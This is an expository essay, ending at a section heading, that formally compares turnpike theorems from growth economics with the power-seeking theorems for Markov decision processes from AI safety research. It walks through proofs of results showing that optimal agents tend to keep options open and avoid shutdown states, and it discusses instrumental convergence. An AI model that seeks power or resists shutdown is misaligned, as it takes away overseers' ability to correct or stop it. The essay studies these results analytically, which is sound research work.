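# Turnpike theorems and power-seeking theorems for Markov decision processes: a formal comparison

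## What do the two theorems claim, and who has connected them?

In a turnpike theorem, a result from the economics of growth, two planners start with the same stocks of goods and have many years to build them up, but want very different things at the end. Under the theorem's conditions, the best plan for each spends nearly all of those years close to the same path, the one on which the economy grows fastest. In a power-seeking theorem, a result from research on AI safety, an agent can make a move that leaves many outcomes open or one that leaves few. If the environment has certain symmetries, keeping many outcomes open is the better move for most of the goals the agent could have.

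In both cases, agents with different goals behave alike on the way to them, so the same mathematics might explain both. Checking this requires some terms from each field.

### Markov decision processes

Power-seeking theorems are about Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of moving to each possible next state, which depend only on the current state and the chosen action.

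Suppose a taxi driver works in a town with three districts: the centre, the harbour and the suburb. The state is the cab's current district. Each hour the driver can work there or drive to another district. Every trip takes exactly one hour, though in a more realistic model traffic could make a trip fail with some probability. A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, such as "in the suburb, drive to the centre; in the centre, work".

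The running reward is what the driver receives each hour: 30 for working in the centre, 20 for working in either of the other districts, and nothing for driving. The terminal reward comes once, at the end, and depends on the final state. For example, the company might pay a bonus of 50 for handing over the cab in a particular district. The horizon is the number of hours in the shift. With a finite horizon, the best action often depends on the hours left as well as the state, so the rule for choosing actions must take both into account.

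When a problem has no last hour, the total reward can be infinite. The usual remedy is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each period of delay. At a factor of 0.9, a fare of 30 three hours from now counts as 30 × 0.9³, or about 21.9, and 30 an hour forever, starting now, adds up to 300. One can think of the factor of 0.9 as a one-in-ten chance each hour that the cab breaks down for good. A driver with a factor near 1 is called patient.

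Suppose a shift of T hours starts in the suburb and the bonus is at the harbour. A driver who goes straight to the harbour and works there earns 20(T − 1) + 50. A driver who goes to the centre, works there, and leaves for the harbour in the last hour earns 30(T − 2) + 50, which is more when T exceeds 4. If the bonus is in the suburb instead, a driver who never leaves earns 20T + 50, and one who works in the centre and comes back earns 30(T − 2) + 50, which is more when T exceeds 6. In any shift of seven hours or more, the driver therefore earns the most by working in the centre, which is the turnpike in this example, for all but one or two hours, wherever the bonus is and however large.

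### The turnpike theorem and where it came from

In growth theory, goods take the place of districts. The state of an economy is a list of stocks, one number for each good, and the planner chooses among production activities. Each activity uses certain amounts of goods at the start of a period and produces certain amounts at the end. Economists record these amounts in an input matrix A and an output matrix B, where a_ij and b_ij are the amounts of good i that activity j uses and produces when it runs at unit level.

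For example, a village can do three things with its grain and tools, each taking one period. Farming uses one unit of grain and one tool and returns one and a half of each. Trading with merchants turns a unit of either good into a unit of the other. Storage keeps a good as it is. If both stocks must grow at the same rate, the village grows fastest by holding equal amounts of grain and tools and farming with all of them, which multiplies both stocks by 1.5 per period. These equal proportions are the village's von Neumann ray.

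Suppose the villagers start with 8 units of grain and no tools, and want as many tools as possible after ten periods. In growth theory's terms, their target is only tools. They should trade half the grain for tools in the first period, farm for the next eight, and trade all their grain for tools in the last, which leaves them with 8 × 1.5⁸, or about 205, tools. If they want only grain, they should do the same for the first nine periods and trade all their tools for grain in the tenth. With fifty periods, they should farm for forty-eight and trade only in the first and last.

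The general theorem bounds the total number of periods that an optimal path can spend outside any chosen margin around the ray. The bound depends on the margin, the starting stocks and the target, but not on the horizon, so the share of time spent outside the margin shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. Keeler (1970), in *A Twisted Turnpike*, wrote that long efficient paths of accumulation "remain near a Neumann ray most of the time".

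The ray predates the turnpike theorem. John von Neumann published his growth model in German in 1937 and in English translation in 1945. He proved that an economy built from such recipes has an equilibrium in which all stocks grow together at the greatest possible rate. At the equilibrium prices, the activities in use break even, no other activity makes a profit, and the interest rate equals the growth rate. He did not show why a planner should want to grow the stocks in those proportions, particularly a planner who has no use for half the goods.

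Paul Samuelson took up that question in his first turnpike paper, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation that Khan and Piazza (2009), in *Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry*, date to 29 June 1949. Chu (2021), in *Samuelson Turnpike and Optimal Growth Theory, 1940s–1960s*, describes the paper as a conjecture about optimal growth inspired by von Neumann's 1945 article. As Khan and Piazza read it, Samuelson wanted to show that someone who optimizes over a long but finite time, with fixed starting and final stocks, will stay near von Neumann's path. A planner would then have reason to choose balanced growth even without valuing balance itself.

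Most economists learned of the idea in 1958 from *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis*, by Robert Dorfman, Samuelson and Robert Solow. They compared the ray to a turnpike beside a network of minor roads. On a long enough journey, it is faster to drive to the turnpike and stay on it until near the destination, even if this adds some miles at each end. Their theorem covered only two sectors and paths near the ray, and its proof had a gap. Roy Radner gave a global proof in 1961, using the value-loss argument that most later authors borrowed.

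McKenzie (1976), in *Turnpike Theory*, surveyed and extended the subject, which had by then spread well beyond Samuelson's question. He distinguished three kinds of turnpike. In a middle turnpike, which is Samuelson's, long plans with different starts and different ends come close together in between. In a late turnpike, infinite plans from different starts converge in the distant future. In an early turnpike, finite plans with the same start and different ends agree in their opening periods. The early kind deserves more attention than it usually gets in a comparison with power-seeking, because it is very close to the AI researchers' idea that agents with different goals make the same first moves. Economists turned instead to infinite plans. Khan and Piazza (2018), in *Turnpike Theory, a Current Perspective*, separate the convergence of infinite plans from the classical finite-horizon result,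 because the same name now covers both. Control theorists have kept closer to Samuelson. *Uniform-in-time convergence and turnpike properties of linear-quadratic mean field control problems* (2026) defines the turnpike property as closeness to the solution of a stationary problem for most of a long interval, except near its two ends.

### The power-seeking theorem and where it came from

The other idea began as an informal argument. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that a capable AI system would probably pursue certain intermediate goals whatever its final goal was. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the usual candidates as staying in existence, keeping one's final goals from being altered, gaining resources and information, improving one's cognition, and keeping options open. Tarsney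 notes that Omohundro and Bostrom hardly discussed power as such in these early papers. Later writers adopted "power" as the general term because nearly everything on the list increases what an agent can do.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom's formulation combines: that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. Money, for example, would help most people with most of their plans, but few people rob banks to get it. Thorstad thinks the case for AI catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity, and argues that the existing theorems don't establish it. The theorems do address what agents pursue, but only by assuming that each agent perfectly maximizes a single reward function.

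There was an early toy model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent moves resources among regions and the allocation in one period generates the resources of the next. Of all the power-seeking models this one looks most like growth theory. Most later theorems, however, build on a different framework, which Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, first set out for MDPs without chance. They drew the reward of every state independently from the same distribution and asked what the optimal policies had in common as the discount factor approached 1. In a small grid world from a standard AI textbook, with one square standing for shutdown, they found that 10/11 of reward functions have Blackwell-optimal policies that avoid that square. (A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1.)

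*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, the version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, allows for chance and replaces the probability distribution with a count. Suppose the taxi driver comes to a fork. One road leads to an island with a single district, and the other crosses a bridge to two districts. Every district is an hour away, she can't come back, and she will work in whichever district she picks. The rates are 10, 20 and 30, but nobody knows which district pays which. In four of the six possible orders, the best-paid district is over the bridge, and in the other two it is on the island.

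Turner and his co-authors generalise this. They take any reward function and form its orbit, the set of all reward functions obtained by permuting which state receives which reward. They then compare how many members of the orbit favour each option. If the larger option contains a copy of the smaller one, in a sense they define precisely, then in every orbit at least as many members favour the larger option as favour the smaller. This is what "most reward functions" means in these theorems. If the larger option also contains something extra, as it does over the bridge, then in some orbits strictly more members favour it. The paper has parallel results for POWER, a measure of how well an agent could do from a given state on average over many possible goals.

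### The published link

Only one sentence in print connects the two literatures. In the related work section of the 2019 version of their paper, Turner and colleagues describe turnpike theory as the study of "a similar notion", in which certain paths of accumulation are more likely to be optimal, and cite McKenzie's 1976 article. In the final version, the sentence comes earlier, after a remark that others had already studied the convergence of behaviour, form or function. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats it: turnpike theory "studies how certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal".

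There seems to be no fuller comparison, formal or informal, by researchers on either topic. Searches of preprints, the open web and the forums where AI-safety researchers post their work found none.

The sentence is a fair pointer, but it describes the turnpike theorem slightly inaccurately. The theorem establishes that the best plan runs close to the turnpike for most of its length. The turnpike itself is usually not optimal. If the villagers who want tools farm to the end and never make the last trade, they finish with 4 × 1.5⁹, or about 154, tools (and as much unwanted grain), while the best plan yields 205. "Tend to be optimal" also suggests a statistic over goals, which the power-seeking theorems use and McKenzie's theorem does not.

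### Two easy misreadings

Both theorems can be summarized using the word "most", but it refers to periods in the turnpike theorem and to reward functions in the power-seeking theorem. For every target that meets its conditions, the turnpike theorem bounds the number of periods that the optimal path can spend away from the ray. The power-seeking theorem allows exceptions. In two of the six orders the driver should take the road to the island, and the theorem doesn't show whether a particular driver has one of those orders. It also doesn't imply that an agent spends most of its time with its options open. The driver who crosses the bridge can choose between two districts for one hour, then picks one and has no choices left. Turner and his co-authors point out that their theorem about long-run average reward concerns where agents tend to end up and doesn't determine which actions take them there.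 In a turnpike theorem, optimal paths share a route, while the end depends on what the planner wants.

Unlike turnpike results, the 2021 paper's propositions on keeping options open do not need a long view. They hold at every discount factor from 0 to 1. The word "farsighted" in the 2019 title suggests otherwise, and the main theorem of that version did concern the limit as the discount factor goes to 1. At the fork, all three districts are equally far away, so impatience scales down their pay by the same amount, and the count is four to two whether the driver will work there for one hour or for thirty years. In the suburb-to-centre example, by contrast, a driver with the bonus in the suburb and only four hours to work should never leave, so there is no turnpike.

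The results for every discount factor require symmetry. The larger option must contain a copy of the smaller one that matches it step by step, including delays, and Turner and his co-authors concede that few environments satisfy this. Their theorem on average reward compares only the long-run patterns of states that an agent can settle into, not what happens on the way, so it applies much more widely. It is also the only place in the paper where an unlimited horizon matters.

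## How does the proof of a turnpike theorem work?

The villagers who start with 8 units of grain farm in eight of their ten periods because a period without farming loses them growth that they can't recover later, not because they value farming for its own sake. The proof of the turnpike theorem measures this loss using prices at which the total value of the stocks can't grow faster than a certain rate, whatever the planner does. We can then use these prices to calculate how many slower periods a plan can include and still match a simple alternative.

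### The von Neumann equilibrium

Let x be the list of levels at which the economy runs its activities, p a list of prices and α a growth factor. With the input matrix A and the output matrix B, these form a von Neumann equilibrium if

Bx ≥ αAx

pB ≤ αpA

pBx > 0

The inequality Bx ≥ αAx means that the activities together produce at least α times as much of every good as they use, so the economy can repeat the period at α times the scale. The inequality pB ≤ αpA means that no activity's outputs are worth more than α times its inputs. If a producer borrows the cost of the inputs and repays α for every unit borrowed, no activity makes a profit. The condition pBx > 0 only requires the economy to produce some good with a positive price.

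Multiplying Bx ≥ αAx by the prices p and pB ≤ αpA by the activity levels x gives pBx = αpAx, so the activities in use break even. Under von Neumann's assumptions about the matrices, α is the largest factor by which all stocks can grow together. QuantEcon's online lecture *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* computes the activity levels, prices and growth factor with linear programming and a two-player zero-sum game.

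In the village, only farming runs in equilibrium, α is 1.5, and grain and tools can both have a price of 1. A unit of grain and a tool, together worth 2, become goods worth 3, which is exactly 1.5 times as much. Trade turns something worth 1 into something else worth 1, and storage leaves it at 1, so both fall short of the 1.5 they would need to break even. Other prices would also do, provided that neither good costs more than 1.5 times as much as the other. (Which of these price lists best reflects the long-run value of holding a good matters later, in the comparison with POWER.)

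The proof uses the prices only to put an upper bound on growth, not to measure what the planner wants. For example, if the villagers who want tools skip the last trade, they finish with goods worth about 308, compared with 205 under their best plan, but half of the 308 is grain, which is of no use to them.

### What the theorem promises

In the original problem, the planner wants final stocks in fixed proportions, such as two tools to each unit of grain, and as much as possible in those proportions. Let ȳ be the list of amounts in one such bundle. If the planner can throw surplus goods away at no cost, then, as McKenzie (1967), in *Maximal Paths in the von Neumann Model*, points out, the problem is equivalent to maximizing

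ρ(z) = the smallest of the ratios z_i/ȳ_i, over the goods i that the planner wants,

where z is the final stock. This is the number of complete bundles in z. Someone who wants two tools with each unit of grain, and ends with 10 tools and 9 units of grain, has 5 bundles and 4 units of grain left over.

Radner's *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal* (1973), which reprints the 1961 proof, allows any homogeneous preference over final stocks. Here, this means that ρ measures the preference and doubling every stock doubles ρ.

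To state the theorem, describe each period by its mix of activities, that is, each activity's share of the total. In the village the equilibrium mix is all farming. The theorem is then:

For every margin ε > 0, there is a number N, independent of the horizon T, such that an optimal path's mix is more than ε from the equilibrium mix in at most N periods.

Stocks depend on activities in a simple, linear way, so the same statement holds for the proportions of goods, with the margin suitably adjusted.

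The order of "for every" and "there is" matters. If N could depend on T, the theorem would be trivially true, since a path of T periods can't spend more than T of them anywhere.

### The proof

Let y_0 be the starting stocks, which include some of every good, and let y_t be the stocks after t periods. The proof must bound τ, the number of periods in which an optimal path uses a mix further than ε from the equilibrium mix.

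Assume that the equilibrium mix is the only one that breaks even at the prices p. Then the output of every other mix is worth less than α times its input. Radner's value-loss lemma strengthens this by showing that for every ε > 0 there is a δ < 1 such that the output of any mix further than ε from equilibrium is worth at most δα times its input.

The lemma follows from a standard argument about continuous functions. For every mix at a distance of at least ε from the ray, the ratio of the value of its output to α times the value of its input is below 1. This ratio changes continuously from one mix to the next, and the set of these mixes is closed and bounded, so one of them has the largest ratio. That ratio is δ (or, if it is zero, δ can be any small positive number). Without the lemma, a path might stay away from the ray forever while its proportional loss of value in each period shrank towards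 zero.

In an ordinary period, then, the value of the stocks grows by a factor of at most α, and in each of the τ exceptional periods by at most δα. Over the whole path,

p·y_T ≤ δ^τ α^T p·y_0,

where p·y is the total value of the stocks y. There is no discounting in this sum. If late losses counted for less than early ones, the accounts would need more work, as they do for Markov decision processes with a discount factor.

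The next step is to find a comparison path whose score the optimal path must at least match. The planner could discard part of the starting stocks so that the remainder, y, lies on the von Neumann ray, and then let y grow along the ray. After T periods the stocks are α^T y, and because ρ is homogeneous, their score is α^T ρ(y). This path is usually not optimal, since it wastes goods at the start and may leave the wrong proportions at the end. But it is feasible, so the optimal path must score at least α^T ρ(y).

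**Putting them together.** It remains to connect the score with the value. Only relative prices matter for an equilibrium, so one can scale all of them up until p·z is at least ρ(z) for every stock z. It is enough that one of the wanted goods, i, has a price of at least 1/ȳ_i. Then p·z ≥ p_i z_i ≥ z_i/ȳ_i ≥ ρ(z). This gives

α^T ρ(y) ≤ ρ(y_T) ≤ p·y_T ≤ δ^τ α^T p·y_0.

The factor α^T appears at both ends and cancels. What is left is δ^τ ≥ ρ(y)/(p·y_0), or

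τ ≤ ln(p·y_0/ρ(y)) / ln(1/δ).

The bound doesn't depend on the horizon. Its numerator depends on how much the comparison path wastes, and its denominator on how much a path loses in each period away from the ray. A longer plan raises the upper limit on the optimal path's score and the comparison path's score by the same factor, so the optimal path can't waste any more than it could under a shorter plan.

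The bound is exact in the village example. With only grain to start with, the villagers can't reach the ray by throwing things away, so their comparison path begins with a period of trade. They then farm to the end and have 4 × 1.5^(T−1) tools. In a period without any farming, the value of their stocks can't grow, so δ is 2/3 for such periods. The number of tools can't exceed the total value, so the best plan must satisfy 4 × 1.5^(T−1) ≤ (2/3)^τ × 1.5^T × 8, or (2/3)^τ ≥ 1/3. This allows at most two periods without farming, and the best plan for tools has exactly two.

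### An economy with three goods

The village grows so fast on the ray that joining it is worthwhile almost at once. When the growth advantage is smaller, the length of the plan matters more. For example, an economy might have three goods, A, B and M (the letters now stand for goods, not matrices). In one period, a unit of A or B becomes 1.05 units of the same good, while a unit of M, the turnpike, becomes 1.10 units of M. Alternatively, the planner can spend the period converting any good into any other, one for one.

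A planner starts with one unit of A and wants as much as possible of a single good after T periods. If that good is M, the planner should convert at once, which gives 1.10^(T−1) units. If it is A, the planner can stay in A, which gives 1.05^T, or convert to M, let it grow and convert back, which gives 1.10^(T−2). If it is B, the planner can convert directly, which gives 1.05^(T−1), or go through M, which gives 1.10^(T−2).

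| Periods | A, staying in A | A, through M | B, directly | B, through M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.158 | 1.100 | 1.103 | 1.100 |
| 4 | 1.216 | 1.210 | 1.158 | 1.210 |
| 5 | 1.276 | 1.331 | 1.216 | 1.331 |
| 10 | 1.629 | 2.144 | 1.551 | 2.144 |
| 50 | 11.5 | 97.0 | 10.9 | 97.0 |

With four periods, the planner who wants A does slightly better by keeping A than by converting it. With five or more, all three planners do best by converting A into M immediately. Their plans are then identical until the last period, when the planners who want A or B convert M into what they want and the planner who wants M keeps it.

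The proof gives nearly the same answer without searching through the plans. With all prices set to 1, the value of the stock grows by a factor of 1.10 per period when all of it is growing as M, by 1.05 when it is growing as A or B, and not at all during a conversion. Each period off M therefore reduces the final value by a factor of at least 1.10/1.05. The comparison path, through M and out again, ends with 1.10^(T−2) units, which is smaller than the lossless maximum of 1.10^T by a factor of 1.21. An optimal plan can't lose more than that, so if it spends τ periods off M, then (1.10/1.05)^τ ≤ 1.21. This gives τ ≤ 4.1, or at most four periods off M, for any horizon.

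The best plans of five or more periods spend only two periods off M, or one if the target is M. But a bound that holds for every T can't be smaller than four, because in a four-period plan, the planner who wants A spends all four periods off M.

Counting conversions separately closes the gap. Each conversion loses a factor of 1.10, so converting into M and back out loses a factor of 1.21, which is the whole allowance. A plan that makes both conversions would exceed the allowance if it spent even one extra period in A or B. A plan for A that never converts can grow A for four periods within the allowance, but not five. This is why the best plan changes at T = 5.

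So far the count includes only periods in which none of the stock grows as M. If we also count periods in which at least half of the stock does something else, the loss in each period may be smaller, so the bound rises to 8. For periods in which at least a tenth does something else, it is 41. These bounds are the numbers N for three choices of the margin, and they hold for plans of any length. They are much larger than necessary, since the best plans from T = 5 on keep everything in M for all but two periods.

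### What the assumptions do

Radner considered the most restrictive assumptions to be that the preference over final stocks is homogeneous and that only the ray's direction maximizes profit at the equilibrium prices.

Homogeneity ensures that the planner still cares about growth when the stocks are large. Suppose the villagers want 100 tools and have no use for any more. They can trade half their grain, farm for seven periods and trade again, which gives them about 137 tools after nine periods. If they have fifty periods, they could leave the grain in storage for the first forty-one and still get all the tools they want. That plan is optimal, but it stays off the ray most of the time. Satisfaction can rise more and more slowly without causing this problem. A villager whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of the number of tools has the same best plan as one who counts tools.

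The comparison path must also be worth something to the planner, because otherwise its score is zero and the bound on τ is infinite. A planner who wants A doesn't value M itself, so the argument for the three-good economy works only because M can become A in the last period. If M couldn't become anything else, this planner would never leave A, however long the plan. The same difficulty arises in Markov decision processes where an agent can't undo a move.

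The bound in the proof still depends on the target, through ρ, so the proof doesn't rule out that planners with increasingly extreme targets spend more and more time off the ray. Panek (2021), in *The minimal-time growth problem and ‘very strong’ turnpike theorem*, considers a planner who has to reach certain stocks as soon as possible, and recalls an earlier theorem on that problem. The theorem assumes that the largest amount the planner requires of any good is at most some fixed multiple of the smallest. Under this condition, the bound on the number of periods away from the ray doesn't depend on the target. The condition excludes, for instance, a series of planners who all want the same amount of grain but ever larger numbers of tools.

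In Radner's problem, one can often do without such a limit. Suppose that every price is positive and that y, the part of the starting stocks that lies on the ray, contains some of every good. Let v be the value of whichever good in y is worth least in total. For any final stock z, let m be the largest of the ratios z_i/y_i. Then z contains at most m times as much of each good as y does, so a planner who never prefers having less scores it at mρ(y) or below. The good with the largest ratio is by itself worth at least mv, so p·z is at least mv. Together these give ρ(z) ≤ ρ(y) × (p·z)/v. With this in place of ρ(z) ≤ p·z, the score ρ(y) cancels from the chain of inequalities along with α^T, and what remains is

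δ^τ ≥ v/(p·y_0).

The bound contains neither the horizon nor the target. If the villagers start with 4 units of grain and 4 tools, v is 4 and the starting stocks are worth 8, so (2/3)^τ ≥ 1/2 and τ is at most 1. No best plan from that start has more than one period without farming, whether the villagers want only tools, only grain, or a thousand tools for each unit of grain. The theorem can therefore give one bound for a whole population of planners, which makes it easier to compare with a theorem that counts over goals.

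A limit on lopsided targets is more useful for determining when the exceptional periods occur, which Radner's count leaves open. The proof doesn't rule out a plan that leaves the ray halfway through and comes back. Panek rules it out for a planner who wants to meet the targets as soon as possible, using a tighter condition. When the required amount of each good is divided by that good's share on the ray, the largest ratio must be at most α times the smallest. Growth along the ray then meets the last requirement at most one period after the first. Under this condition, if the optimal plan is unique and reaches the ray early enough, it stays there, except perhaps in the final period.

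### When several directions are equally profitable

The assumption that only one mix breaks even fails in ordinary cases. Suppose that in one period a farmer can turn seeds into 1.1 times as many seedlings, or seedlings into 1.1 times as many seeds, and can also store either. If both stocks must grow at the same rate, the farmer should hold equal amounts and run both activities at once. This is the von Neumann ray, with α = 1.1 and both prices equal to 1, but at those prices each activity also breaks even by itself.

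A farmer who starts with only seeds, and wants as many seeds as possible after an even number of periods, should turn everything into seedlings, then everything into seeds, and so on. This plan loses no value. To reach the ray, the farmer would have to hold back half the seeds for a period, which would slow growth for no benefit. The best plan therefore never comes near the ray, even if it lasts a thousand periods.

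The von Neumann facet is the set of all mixes that break even at the equilibrium prices. In Radner's case it is a single mix, and here it consists of every combination of the two activities. The value-loss argument still works if one measures distance to the facet instead of the ray, because every mix off the facet loses value. It shows that long optimal paths spend nearly all their time near the facet. McKenzie extended the theorems of his 1976 survey to models of this kind.

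Whether a path also approaches the ray depends on how stocks evolve on the facet. The seeds and seedlings alternate instead of approaching it. In other economies, any path that stays on the facet approaches the ray, and optimal paths then do too. Even then, some versions of the theorem limit the time off the ray only to a small fraction of the plan, rather than to a fixed number of periods. A limit of one per cent allows 10 periods off the ray in a thousand-period plan and 10,000 in a million-period plan.

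Panek (2020), in *Almost “very strong” multilane turnpike effect in a non-stationary Gale economy*, works with a bundle of rays that all have the greatest rate of growth, and restates Radner's lemma for the distance to the bundle. The technology in this model can also change from one period to the next, so each period has its own value loss for a given distance. These losses could shrink towards zero over time, so Panek has to assume that they don't.

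Tsukui (1966), in *Turnpike Theorem in a Generalized Dynamic Input-Output System*, proved that in economies built from finitely many basic activities, like all the examples here, efficient paths lie exactly on the facet for most of the plan, not just near it. He combined the turnpike theorem for stocks with a second one for prices, in which the prices that support the optimal plan stay close to the equilibrium prices most of the time. An activity that loses money at the equilibrium prices also loses money at prices close enough to them. Because there are only finitely many activities, the same degree of closeness is enough for all of them, and in those periods the planner has no reason to run any loss-making activity, even at a low level. In the three-good economy, the planner therefore keeps the whole stock in M between the conversions.

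### The same proof for a running reward

The planners so far have cared only about final stocks. If a planner instead receives some utility u_t in each period, the accounts use sums in place of products. Let u* be the highest utility that the economy can sustain with constant stocks k*, and suppose that there are prices at which

u_t + p·(k_t − k_{t−1}) ≤ u*

in every period, where k_t is the stock at the end of period t. A planner can enjoy more than u* for a while, but only by running down stocks worth at least the difference. Suppose also that any period further than ε from the turnpike falls short of u* by at least some fixed amount d. Adding up T periods, of which τ are that far away, gives

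total utility ≤ Tu* − p·(k_T − k_0) − τd.

For comparison, let the planner move to k* in s periods, collecting a total utility of U on the way, and stay there. This plan yields U + (T − s)u*. The optimal plan must yield at least as much, so

τd ≤ su* − U + p·(k_0 − k_T).

If stocks can't grow without limit, the right-hand side has a bound that doesn't depend on T, and so does τ.

Control theorists now call this value-loss condition strict dissipativity, and they use a "storage function" of the state where growth theorists use the value of the stocks. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) reports that strict dissipativity implies a result of the same form as Radner's, in which, for every ε, the time spent further than ε from the turnpike has a bound that doesn't depend on the horizon.

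## How does the proof of a power-seeking theorem work?

The proof of a power-seeking theorem pairs off reward functions, whereas Radner's proof takes one planner at a time and limits how many periods that planner can waste. If the smaller of two options is better under some reward function, swapping the rewards of a few states gives another reward function in the same orbit under which the larger option is better. Different reward functions never get the same partner, so within each orbit, the larger option is better under at least as many reward functions as the smaller option is.

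At the fork, the taxi driver can go to the island or cross the bridge to one of two districts, A and B. If the island pays 30, A pays 20 and B pays 10, she should go to the island. If the rates of the island and A are swapped, she should cross the bridge. The same swap turns the other order in which the island pays 30 into one that favours the bridge. B pays 30 in the two remaining orders, so they favour the bridge too, making four orders that favour the bridge and two that favour the island.

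To turn this into a theorem, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* first describes options in a way that lets one swap the states inside them.

### Options as lists of visits

Suppose an agent starts in some state and follows a fixed policy. Its visit distribution is a list with one number per state, the expected number of visits to that state, where a visit t periods from now counts as only γ^t of a visit and γ is the discount factor. In symbols,

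f(γ) = E[e_0 + γe_1 + γ²e_2 + …],

where e_t is a list with a 1 for the state the agent is in after t periods and a 0 for every other state, and E is the average over chance. With γ = 0.9, a driver who takes the island road visits the fork once and the island 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 times. The numbers always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here.

In these theorems the reward depends only on the state, so the driver earns a district's rate for every hour she is there. Her total discounted reward is the sum, over all states, of the state's reward times her discounted number of visits to it. Each policy therefore gives a list of discounted visit counts, one for each state. There are finitely many policies, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing from a finite set of these lists, which are the agent's options.

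An option is non-dominated if, for some reward function and some discount factor, it is strictly better than every other option. If the driver could move freely between A and B, alternating between them would be dominated, because staying in whichever gives more reward would always be at least as good. Leaving out the dominated options never changes the best reward an agent can get. An option that is non-dominated at one discount factor between 0 and 1 is non-dominated at all of them, because for any reward function at one factor, Turner and his co-authors construct another that has the same optimal policies at a different factor.

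A permutation can swap some pairs of states and leave the other states alone. One set of options contains a copy of another if such a permutation turns every list in the second set into a list in the first, at every discount factor. At the driver's fork, the island road offers one option and the bridge offers two. Swapping the island with A turns the island option into one of the bridge options, so the bridge's set of options contains a copy of the island road's.

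### The pairing argument

Let S be the smaller set of options and L the larger, and suppose L contains a copy of S. Write V(S, r) for the best total reward that any option in S gives under the reward function r. Suppose r favours the smaller set, so that V(S, r) > V(L, r), and let r′ be the reward function after the swap. Then

V(L, r′) ≥ V(S, r) > V(L, r) ≥ V(S, r′).

The first inequality holds because L includes the copy of S, which is worth exactly as much under r′ as S is under r. The second is the assumption. The third holds because swapping twice changes nothing, so S is worth exactly as much under r′ as its copy is under r, and L includes that copy. The larger set is therefore better under r′.

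Swapping twice gives back r, so two different reward functions can't have the same partner. Therefore, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour L as strictly favour S. A reward function for which L and S tie counts for neither side. One example is a constant reward function, which is the only member of its orbit.

The proof needs another condition when the agent has other choices. If the driver can also turn back, the island road is optimal only if it is better than both turning back and crossing the bridge. A swap that changed the value of turning back could therefore break the pairing. To prevent this, the theorems require, in one form or another, that the swap can leave the remaining options unchanged.

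The same argument works if r is a probability distribution over reward functions, representing uncertainty about what the agent wants. Permuting the states permutes the distribution, and the orbit is the set of distributions that result. If the rewards of all states are independent and identically distributed, permuting the states leaves the distribution unchanged, so the orbit has only one member. The claim about "most" members of the orbit then becomes an inequality between probabilities under that distribution.

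### POWER, and the results for every discount factor

Turner and his co-authors take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − r(s)].

Here V*(s, γ) is the best total discounted reward the agent can get from state s, r(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. The definition subtracts r(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The factor in front turns the total into an average per period, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

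Suppose the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The island has POWER 1/2, since a driver there can only stay. A place from which she can reach either of two districts and stay there has POWER 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. With three districts it would be 3/4. These numbers depend on the distribution. If only the island can have a positive reward, it has the most POWER, so a general statement about POWER also has to be a statement about most distributions.

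Proposition 6.6 compares the POWER of two states, s and s′. If the options at s contain a copy of the non-dominated options at s′, then at every discount factor from 0 to 1, s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions with bounded rewards. The proof uses the chain of inequalities above, with averages in place of single rewards.

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions available in the same state. Suppose the options that begin with action a contain a copy of the options that begin with action a′. If the agent can't return to its present state after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions. If the agent can reach the states that follow these actions only by taking a or a′ now, then a is also optimal at least as often as a′ for most distributions. Both conclusions hold at every discount factor.

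In each proposition, the result is strict in some orbits if the larger set has a non-dominated option outside the copy. The two conclusions about actions are separate, and in some environments seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. The comparisons also hold only in pairs. State B may rank above state A under most distributions, and state C above state B under most distributions, even if the full ranking of C above B above A does not hold under most distributions.

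### Average reward and shutdown

A swap cannot turn a one-hour trip into a two-hour one, but the length of the trip does not affect long-run reward per period. Multiplying each visit distribution by 1 − γ and letting γ approach 1 removes the trip from the description. This gives a recurrent state distribution (RSD), the long-run share of time that a policy spends in each state. A driver who ends up on the island has an RSD with a 1 for the island and a 0 for everything else, however long she took to get there. An average-optimal policy has an RSD with the highest average reward under its reward function.

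Theorem 6.13 applies the pairing argument to RSDs. Let L and S now be two sets of RSDs available from the agent's starting state. Suppose that L contains a copy of S, and that no state with a positive share in either set has a positive share in any non-dominated RSD outside L and S. Then for most reward functions, L is average-optimal at least as often as S. The second condition again ensures that the swap does not affect the remaining options.

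Corollary 6.14 needs almost no symmetry. Suppose the agent can be sure of reaching, and then staying in, either of two states x and y. Then average-optimal policies end up somewhere other than x for at least as many members of every orbit as they end up in x. For the proof, let S contain only "stay in x" and let L contain every other RSD, including "stay in y". Swapping x and y turns S into a copy of itself inside L. S and L together contain every RSD, so there are no others for the swap to affect. If there is a third state in which the agent can stay, the inequality is strict in some orbits.

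An agent may still pass through x on its way elsewhere, as a robot may cross the middle of a room without staying there. But if the model represents shutdown as a state that an agent can never leave, an agent that tends to end up elsewhere must avoid shutdown entirely.

Turner and his co-authors illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules but not its scoring. In one position, moving left kills the player immediately, and the game stays on a "game over" screen. Moving in other directions lets the player reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. For most reward functions over screens, not moving left is average-optimal, even though few of these functions resemble the game's real score.

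### A fork with a hub

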